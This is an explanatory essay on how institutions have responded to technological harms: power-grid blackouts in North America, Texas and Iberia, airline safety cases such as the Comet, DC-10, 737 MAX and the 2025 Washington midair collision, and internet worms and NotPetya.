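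Electrical fires have been harder to reduce. The National Fire Protection Association, which now publishes the code, estimated that electrical faults started 47,700 home fires in 2011 and that these killed 418 people. Its yearly average for 2015 to 2019 was almost the same, at 46,700 fires and 390 deaths. New editions of the code mostly apply to new wiring, so a house from the 1950s can keep its old circuits.

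### How a blackout spreads

Shocks and fires usually harm the people in one building, but a fault on a connected grid can cut power to a whole country. This happens because electricity flows along every available path at once. Suppose three identical lines carry 600 megawatts each to a city, and each can safely carry 1,000. If one fails, the other two immediately carry 900 each. If a second fails before anyone can reduce the load, the third has to carry 1,800, and its protective equipment shuts it off. Power then surges onto more distant lines, and generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage. Engineers call this a cascade. It can start with a fallen tree, a badly set relay or a solar storm.

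To prevent cascading failures, operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. It offers less protection if something else goes wrong soon afterwards. In July 2025 a broken wire took a major Czech line out of service, and a couple of minutes later generation dropped unexpectedly in one part of the system. The remaining lines became overloaded and parts of the country lost power, according to *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

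On November 9, 1965, a relay in Ontario shut off a heavily loaded line because engineers had set the relay for smaller flows. Four parallel lines failed within seconds, and the power they had been carrying surged into New York State. About 30 million people in the American Northeast and Ontario lost electricity, some for 13 hours. In 1968 the power companies set up a national reliability council, which wrote operating standards but could not enforce them.

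The voluntary system lasted almost four decades. In August 1996, power lines in Oregon sagged into trees, and the resulting cascade blacked out much of the American West. On August 14, 2003, lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility had not cut back. A software fault had also silenced the alarms in its control room, so the operators did not realise how many lines they had lost. The blackout left some 50 million people without power. The 1996 blackout was a precursor incident, a smaller accident with the same cause, but the voluntary rules had not ensured that utilities kept their lines clear of trees.

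Congress made reliability standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards became binding in June 2007, more than 41 years after the 1965 blackout, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. No American blackout since then has matched the one in 2003. That is encouraging but doesn't prove that the standards work, because the two great northeastern blackouts were 38 years apart.

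### Texas in 2021

Mandatory standards help only with the dangers they cover, and for years they did not require power plants to prepare for cold. In February 2011 a freeze disabled plants across Texas and the Southwest and led to rolling blackouts. FERC and NERC staff then recommended basic winterization, such as insulating pipes, maintaining the heating cables on them and building windbreaks. They made similar recommendations after cold spells in 2014 and 2018.

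The next severe freeze came in February 2021. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), plants failed through the night of February 14 while demand for heating reached a winter record. A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and many generators disconnect if it stays too low for too long. In the early hours of February 15, operators at ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, had nine minutes to raise the frequency before another 17,000 megawatts of generation shut down, which might have shut down the whole grid. They raised it after more than four minutes by cutting off power to customers.

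The emergency cuts prevented a total collapse, but they lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days in freezing weather. FERC and NERC put the death toll at 210 or more, from causes including hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The state later estimated 246 deaths, Utility Dive reports. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion.

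The cold was unusual but not unprecedented for Texas. Houston had been colder in 1989, and 81 percent of the freeze-related failures in the affected region occurred at temperatures within the plants' own specifications. According to FERC (2021), protecting four types of component could have reduced the outages in Texas by 67 percent. Some of the blackouts made the shortage worse by cutting power to the equipment that supplied gas to power stations.

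In 2021, the Texas grid, which is largely separate from its neighbours, could import little more than 1,000 megawatts. The grid operator for much of the Midwest and South was also short of power, but it brought in nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east and needed far smaller cuts than Texas. Connections between grids prevented many blackouts that year, although they can also spread a failure.

After the 2021 storm, Texas required winterization of power plants and transmission equipment, as ERCOT's *Weatherization* (2026) explains. Federal regulators also approved new cold-weather standards. In January 2025, storms knocked out about 71,000 megawatts of generation across the United States without causing rolling blackouts. The Texas grid also held in January 2026, but The Texas Tribune (2026) cautions that this storm was much less severe than the one in 2021. FERC credited the new standards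 with part of the nationwide improvement that winter, but warned that the system had come "close to the edge". A return of the 2021 temperatures would be a much better test of the new requirements.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off about 47 million people. Texas had run short of power, but Spain was exporting electricity that day, and the weather was mild and sunny. Excessive voltage caused the collapse, which ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the first blackout of its kind.

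Voltage is roughly like the pressure in a water pipe. It depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and lightly loaded power lines raise it. Spanish solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output dropped, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

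In the half hour before the collapse, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and connecting more lines, but both steps raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the sequence of events that followed.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
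| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France shut off |

When a plant disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Emergency systems worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power. These systems cut off customers, which does nothing to lower the voltage. The expert panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

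The panel found several causes. Spain's rules allowed voltage on the main grid to rise to 435 kilovolts, but they also allowed some generators to disconnect at that level. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules permitted. Operators also had to manually connect the devices that absorb reactive power, and they ran out of time.

*The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Morão, 2026) traces these weaknesses to institutions. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, sent renewable plants their settings by email, and changes took days. Conventional plants had a duty to help control the voltage, but nobody had drawn up penalties for failing to do so. Portugal's operator could adjust plants in real time, and none of them disconnected during the Spanish cascade until the whole system was collapsing. Real-time control may have helped, but Portugal also kept its voltage lower, which put less strain on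 its plants.

Spain's rules for voltage control dated from 2000, when the country had few wind and solar farms. Red Eléctrica submitted a replacement in March 2024, and the regulator approved it in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout (Lo Schiavo, 2026). Morão puts the delay at four years.

Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that the combination of events behind the 2025 blackout went far beyond the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single component. But there had been warnings. Voltage had swung abruptly on January 31, March 19, April 22 and April 24, and Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes control-room calls about the swings from January onwards. A consultant points out in pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) that voltage can stay within its formal limits and still change too fast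 to be safe. Operators were watching the limits, so they had no clear rule for when to treat the swings as an emergency.

Power was back across both countries by about 4 a.m. the next day, and some remedies also came quickly. By May 2026, plants with 14.5 gigawatts of capacity, including 6 gigawatts of renewables, were adjusting their reactive power on instruction. Red Eléctrica also keeps more conventional plants running to steady the voltage, which had cost €711 million by April 2026. It reported new voltage swings in the autumn of 2025, and the regulator responded with temporary rule changes. The regulator has said it will review the latest of these within a year (CNMC, 2026). The European panel's recommendations are voluntary, as American reliability standards were until 2007.

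## How did airlines become so safe, and when did they ignore warnings?

Between 1968 and 1977, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on scheduled flights worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, the rate was one for every 13.7 million. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates these rates by dividing passenger deaths by boardings. Boardings suit aviation better than miles because most crashes happen around take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much riskier than a short one.

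| Period | Death risk per boarding | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 2,860 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 1,330 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 127 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 73 |

An airline passenger's risk of dying has fallen by about half every ten years, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. Total deaths have fallen too, even though people now fly far more, whereas on American roads growing traffic cancelled out much of the progress. In 2024, 244 people died on board in nearly 5 billion boardings, compared with the roughly 14,000 who would have died at the 1968–1977 rate.

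Barnett and Reig Torra also sort countries into three groups by safety record. In the two safer groups, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and South Korea, the risk in 2018–2022 was about one in 80 million. In the rest of the world it was more than thirty times as high. But an estimate that low depends on very few crashes. In less than six months from late December 2024, crashes at Muan (South Korea), Washington and Ahmedabad (India) killed 506 people.

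The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, according to EASA's *IATA Annual Safety Report 2024*. There was one in 2023, and the five-year average was five a year. The 2024 rate for all accidents, including minor ones, was 1.13 per million flights. IATA (2025) put the risk of death in North America at zero for every year from 2020 to 2024.

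### How the learning system works

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that the design is safe. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). No single failure may bring the aircraft down, and engineers must show that any combination of failures that could do so is extremely improbable, which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours. That target came from a rough calculation. Airliners once had a serious accident about every million hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of those. If an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, each may account for only a hundredth of that risk:

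(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

Backup systems make such odds possible. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, as long as nothing can disable both at once.

When an airliner crashes, independent investigators look for the cause. In the United States, they work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. They use flight recorders, which record the aircraft's movements and what the crew said before the crash. Their job is to prevent future accidents, and American law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hold back.

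The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order them by issuing an airworthiness directive. An airline that does not comply may not fly the aircraft. Manufacturers also send airlines service bulletins, which describe repairs or improvements but are generally not legally binding.

Investigators used to learn mostly from crashes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the FAA began paying for a confidential reporting system to pass such warnings on. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports,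 and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

Pilots can report only what they notice, so airlines also download data from ordinary flights and search it for signs of trouble, such as an overly fast approach. Many send the data to a shared programme, whose analysts remove the names and look for patterns across the industry. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

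### The Comet and the Grand Canyon

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. On January 10, 1954, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba and all 35 people on board died. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets. Nobody knew the cause, so engineers made dozens of changes to deal with every fault they could think of, especially fire, and flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate.

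The wreck off Naples lay too deep to recover, but the Royal Navy raised most of the one off Elba. Government engineers at Farnborough put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the change in pressure on each flight. Water barely compresses, so a rupture would tear the metal without blowing the fuselage apart. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, a crack spread from the corner of a window. Repeated stress had weakened the metal, the way bending a paperclip back and forth weakens it.

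De Havilland had tested for this, and its test section had lasted more than five times as long. But its engineers had earlier pressurized that section well above normal levels, which unintentionally strengthened the metal at the corners. After the inquiry, manufacturers began fatigue-testing whole airframes and designing structures that would hold even if one part cracked. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. Studying the wreckage had revealed the cause and led to better designs, but it took a second crash because the airline and the authorities had let the aircraft fly again without knowing why the first one broke up.

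The other case changed how governments manage air traffic. On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews had left the controlled airways and were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. A controller knew that both planes were at 21,000 feet and heading for the same general area, but had no duty to warn them.

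Congress paid for more radar and more controllers, but military pilots still flew largely under separate control. In the spring of 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people. That August, President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which gave one new agency, now the FAA, authority over the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared.

The new law came 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, but it didn't end collisions. In 1960, 134 people died when two airliners collided over New York, and in 1986 a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82. Congress then required airliners to carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects the radio signals of other aircraft. It alerts pilots to nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, gives an instruction to climb or descend. Measured from 1956 until airliners had this equipment,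 the adjustment lag was more than thirty years.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The Comet and Grand Canyon investigators had no clear precursor incident to work from, but there was one for the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. On June 12, 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 tore off at about 11,750 feet over Windsor, Ontario, according to French investigators at the BEA.

The door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against its latches. A baggage handler had forced the handle shut although the latches had not fully closed. When the door came off, air rushed out of the cargo hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above collapsed part of the floor, which carried the control cables. The captain lost some of his controls but landed in Detroit with all 67 people alive.

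The NTSB recommended a handle that could not close unless the locks were in place, and changes to protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure, according to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*. FAA staff began preparing a directive, but the head of the FAA and the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division agreed to do without one, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). The company issued service bulletins instead, under what became known as a gentlemen's agreement.

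Fifteen days after Windsor, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor that built the fuselage and doors, wrote a memo to his superiors. He thought more doors would inevitably come open over the next twenty years, and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. His superiors saw the danger but also worried about who would have to pay for the changes, and they did not press the matter with McDonnell Douglas.

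On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door about ten minutes after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas said the aircraft apparently lacked some of the changes approved after Windsor, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Order to modify DC10s in U.S*.

The FAA ordered changes to the door 20 days after the Paris crash. It had issued no such order in the 21 months between Windsor and the crash. The directive, FAA (1974), required airlines to do work that the manufacturer had described in bulletins of October 1972 and August 1973. The agency did not require stronger protection for the floors of large jets until 1975. The FAA was better placed after Windsor than steamboat inspectors were in the 1830s, because it knew the cause, had a remedy for the door and had the legal power to impose it.

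### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply upwards. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and the pilots' manual didn't explain MCAS. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew fought it for several minutes before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

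The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before. The crew stopped the dives by switching off a motor in the tail, with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They landed safely but did not mention the motor in the maintenance log.

On November 7 the FAA issued a directive that reminded pilots how to respond to the fault. FlightGlobal reported that an FAA analysis of December 3 estimated the uncorrected flaw could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The analysts assumed that 99 of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Of the two crews that had faced the fault by then, one had crashed. Those pilots did not have the directive, but the assumption still allowed for very little confusion in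 the cockpit.

The FAA's head later defended the decision to keep the aircraft flying, on the grounds that the agency had believed its directive was sufficient (Aerospace America). A rough calculation shows why the delay may have looked acceptable. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, then 15 crashes would mean

4,800 × 30 ÷ 15 = 9,600 aircraft-years per crash

With some 350 aircraft flying that winter, the FAA could expect one crash in about 27 years, and Boeing was expected to correct the software within months. But the fleet had flown for perhaps 150 aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash, so either the crash was very bad luck or the estimate was far too optimistic.

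On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157 people. The two crashes together killed 346. China grounded the aircraft on March 11 and the United States on March 13. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX discusses the December analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

### Washington, January 2025

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines jet landing at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The FAA had placed a helicopter route along the Potomac River, below the approach to one of the runways. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the route's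 limit.

The helicopter's instructor pilot had twice told the controller that the crew could see the jet and would keep clear of it, but the crew had not positively identified it. More than 68 years after the Grand Canyon collision, the controller was relying on pilots to see and avoid each other in the dark, above a busy city. The jet's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) warned of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, but below 900 feet it gives no instructions for avoiding other aircraft.

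The FAA's systems had recorded thousands of close approaches around the airport.

| Record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
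| Automated reports of risky encounters of all kinds | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 |

Airliners made 944,179 take-offs and landings in the period covered by the first two rows, so one in 62 involved a close approach. Most of these approaches were probably legal, because the figures include cases where a pilot had agreed to keep clear by sight. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the FAA staff who reviewed the 874 automated reports looked mainly for broken rules and classed none of them as a near collision.

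One commonly used figure was reassuring but left out the most dangerous place. Pilots received TCAS instructions to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally, but TCAS gives no such instructions at the low heights where the helicopter route met the approach path. The 85 pilot reports were easy to overlook among the 16,116 about the airport. The airline and the pilots' and controllers' unions all told the NTSB that their data had not shown a heightened risk of collision.

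After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. They repeated the proposal in later years without success. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused because the term applied to traffic on the ground. The Army did not collect flight data that would have shown how often its pilots flew too high. On the stretch of the route that included the crash site, 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the height limit at some point.

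The FAA had also declined to require a receiver that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft. Aircraft in busy airspace only have to broadcast their own position, and the military can claim an exemption. The NTSB had long urged the FAA to require the receiver too, but in November 2024 the agency replied that it would not pursue further requirements "at this time". The NTSB's simulations suggest that such a receiver would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision.

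After the crash, the FAA took six weeks to remove that stretch of the route from its charts. It also stopped controllers from relying on pilots to keep apart by sight in busy airspace (Funk, 2026, *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision*). The NTSB made 50 recommendations in January 2026, but changes were still slow six months later, the Washington Post reported in *After deadly DCA crash, changes have been slow to come, official says* (2026).

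The House and Senate passed competing bills, and on December 7, 2026, committee leaders announced a compromise, the ROTOR Act. They expected Congress to pass it in a year-end package, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The act would require the receivers and make the FAA review helicopter routes nationwide. It would also stop the military from using its exemption for routine or training flights, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

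### Why near misses can reassure people

There were warnings about the DC-10, the MAX and the Washington route before the worst happened, as the normal-technology view would lead us to expect. The authorities had evidence in time to act, but they did too little. Money and convenience were part of the reason. McDonnell Douglas was competing with Lockheed to sell wide-body jets, and a public order about a faulty door would have been bad for business. But people can also misread a near miss when they have nothing to gain from doing so.

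Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this with experiments based on space missions. In one, participants judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or succeeded only through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

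In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a forecast dust storm or wait. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on how often storms disabled a rover. One group also read a paragraph about earlier drives through storms that had ended without damage. The danger felt smaller to people in that group, and they were more likely to drive on.

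Nobody dies if an imaginary rover breaks down, but evidence from real airlines points in a similar direction. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents, including those of their competitors, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

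How people describe a near miss also affects their response. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) asked people about preparing for hurricanes. Those who learned that a house had come through earlier storms unharmed took fewer precautions. The effect disappeared when they also learned that a tree had crushed a neighbour's empty car, which made it easy to imagine someone inside. After Windsor, Applegate thought about the next flight with a broken door, while others could point out that the aircraft had landed safely.

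It isn't always foolish to take comfort from a clean record, but in Washington the record was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose that every close approach had the same chance, p, of ending in a collision. The chance of no collisions in n approaches is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which stays above 5 percent as long as p is below about 3/n. With 15,214 approaches, p could have been as high as about 1 in 5,000. At 390 close approaches a month, that would mean a collision every 13 months on average. So more than three years without one could not rule out a very serious risk. A longer record would have narrowed the range, but only if traffic and flying habits had stayed the same.

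### What the system needs

The learning system works best when there are many flights. With tens of millions a year, even a rare fault usually produces some incidents before it causes a disaster, and investigators can see whether a fix has worked. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, made fewer than 100,000 flights. It flew from 1976 to 2000 without a passenger death. Then one crash near Paris killed 113 people and gave it a worse fatal-crash rate than the ordinary jets of its day.

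Learning from accidents also requires accidents that society can survive. The loss of two Comets was terrible for the families and destroyed the manufacturer's lead in jets, but other airliners kept flying while engineers tested a Comet in a water tank to find the cause. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX for 20 months in the United States because airlines had other aircraft. On September 11, 2001, hijackers exploited a different weakness by using airliners as weapons.

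Investigators also need evidence. They found the Comet's fault with the help of wreckage from the seabed, and they had the recorders from both MAX crashes. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. A few pieces have washed ashore, but nobody has found the main wreckage or the recorders. Investigators could not determine why the plane was lost, so they could not identify a fault to correct.

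Finally, someone has to be clearly responsible for the cause and able to fix it. If a latch is faulty, its manufacturer can redesign it and a regulator can order the new one for every aircraft of that type. The system has done less about harm that doesn't come from crashes, such as the lead in fuel for small piston-engined aircraft. In the Washington collision, the causes were spread across the FAA, the Army and the airlines' schedules. The FAA also both ran the air traffic system and regulated it. The NTSB addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA, which had already rejected proposals from its own controllers.

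## Have institutions kept up with the harms of the internet?

A regulator can ground a faulty type of aircraft, but nobody has that kind of power over the internet, because its equipment and software belong to millions of separate owners. Even so, companies and governments have made ordinary computers much harder to infect than they were in 2001. They have made less progress with social media's effects on young people, partly because researchers still disagree about how harmful those effects are.

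### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without users' help. Morris apparently meant it to spread quietly. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case an administrator had faked a yes. Infected machines soon ran so many copies that they could do little else. By a common but rough estimate, the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet.

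The worm spread partly through a buffer overflow. Many computers ran a program that gave out information about their users on request. The program set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but didn't check the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra bytes overwrote memory that controlled which instruction the computer would run next, directing it to the worm's code.

Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day, although some sites missed the messages because they had disconnected from the network. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency had funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and pass on warnings. Like NASA's reporting system for pilots, the team could share information but could not order anyone to fix anything.

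### The Windows worms

Buffer overflows were still common when Windows computers went online in large numbers. Four major worms exploited them between 2001 and 2004, each after Microsoft had published a patch, or software fix.

| Worm | Patch published | Main outbreak | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | June 18, 2001 | July 19, 2001 | 31 |
| Slammer | July 24, 2002 | January 25, 2003 | 185 |
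| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | 26 |
| Sasser | April 13, 2004 | April 30, 2004 | 17 |

Slammer left no time to react. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached at least 75,000. At the initial rate, a single infected machine would have become 75,000 in

log₂(75,000) × 8.5 seconds ≈ 16.2 × 8.5 ≈ 138 seconds

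The worm slowed itself down by clogging its own connections, but it still infected over 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, so only defences already in place could have helped. Many Bank of America cash machines stopped working, and emergency dispatchers near Seattle had to use paper.

Microsoft changed its practices over about three years. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent employees a memo telling them to put security ahead of new features, and the company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its engineers and search the code for flaws. From October 2003 it published patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. In August 2004 a free update for Windows XP turned on a firewall by default, which blocked the kind of unrequested incoming connections that Blaster and Sasser had relied on. Windows XP had included a firewall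 since 2001, but it did little good because most users never turned it on, just as seat belts did little good when people had to choose to wear them.

Large worm outbreaks became rarer, though Conficker still infected millions of Windows computers starting in late 2008. The adjustment lag, from the Morris worm to the default firewall, was almost 16 years.

### Disclosure, bounties and automated testing

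Until 2003, American companies that lost customers' personal data usually did not have to tell them. A California law that took effect that July required companies to notify the people affected. In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that fraudsters had obtained their records. Officials elsewhere demanded the same for their own residents, and the number notified grew to about 145,000. By 2018, every state had a similar law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. This benefit is modest, and notifying people does not recover data that has already leaked.

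Software companies also began to pay outsiders who reported flaws. Netscape offered the first well-known "bug bounty" for a browser in 1995, Google followed in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. Testers also find flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input to see if it crashes. A crash often points to a flaw such as a buffer overflow. Fuzzing began in 1988, when interference on a phone line during a storm kept crashing programs that Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was trying to use. His students then fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source software since 2016, and by 2025 it had helped find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

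In a June 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people defended themselves against worms by improving browsers, operating systems, testing and patching, without restricting access to computers or the internet. Fuzzers, which test software automatically, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, yet anyone could download them. Defenders could make better use of them than attackers because they had fuller access to their own systems. The US government did try to restrict encryption software, through export controls and a proposal for government backdoors. Court rulings and executive decisions later rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

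Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset" for a brief period, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also think government action on cybersecurity could plausibly have reduced the damage.

Their account fits the Windows worms well, since a single company could repair most of the vulnerable computers. It is harder to tell whether the internet's total harm has fallen, because nobody counts attacks the way governments count road deaths. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Most of these losses came from fraud, which patches do little to prevent. Many victims never report their losses.

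### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with malware that became known as NotPetya. They had broken into the servers of a small company whose tax software, M.E.Doc, was used across the country, and they sent out the malware disguised as an update. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used the software too.

NotPetya spread through a network in two main ways. It entered unpatched computers with EternalBlue, an attack tool developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published in April by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. It also took passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including patched ones, so one unpatched machine could expose a whole company. The program displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to restore the files even if a victim paid.

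In *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), the journalist Andy Greenberg reported a White House estimate that the attack caused more than $10 billion in damage. He also described its effect on Maersk, a Danish company with close to a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity. Maersk had about 150 servers that recorded who could use its network. Each kept a copy of the same data, so the company could easily manage without one, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. Aircraft designers guard against this problem by making sure that a single fault cannot disable every backup.

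One of these servers, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The connection there was too slow to send its data to England, so an employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria, and a colleague took it from there to London. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

The attack supports part of Kapoor and Narayanan's account. Restricting the public's access to software would not have stopped a military agency, and most victims recovered. But Maersk's recovery depended on luck. Microsoft had published the relevant patch 105 days before the attack, and in May the WannaCry worm had used the same NSA tool to disrupt British hospitals, yet many companies still had unpatched computers in June. The attackers had also corrupted software updates, which are the usual way to deliver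 repairs.

The NSA had reportedly used the flaw secretly for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it. If it had told Microsoft earlier, companies would have had years to install the patch before criminals or foreign states had the tool.

### An accident investigator for software

The United States had no standing body to investigate attacks like NotPetya until 2022, when the Cyber Safety Review Board began work. President Biden had ordered its creation in 2021. The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, according to Rosenzweig's *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026), but had much weaker powers. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and could investigate only incidents that the president or one of two senior officials assigned to it (Hanson, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, 2026).

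The board completed three reviews. In the last, published in April 2024, it found that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had let a group linked to China into the email of senior American officials. In January 2025, while the members were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks, the Trump administration dismissed them, officially to save money. Some Republicans had other objections, including Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee and complained that nothing held members accountable for conflicts of interest.

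In late November 2026 the board still had no members. Earlier that month, Microsoft's email service had failed for most of a day, and network trouble had led the FAA to stop departures at every American airport. Microsoft wrote its own account of the email failure. The FAA is investigating the network trouble alongside the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the suspected sources. Officials have not linked either failure to hackers, and it isn't clear that the old board would have reviewed them. It never examined an accidental outage, not even the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

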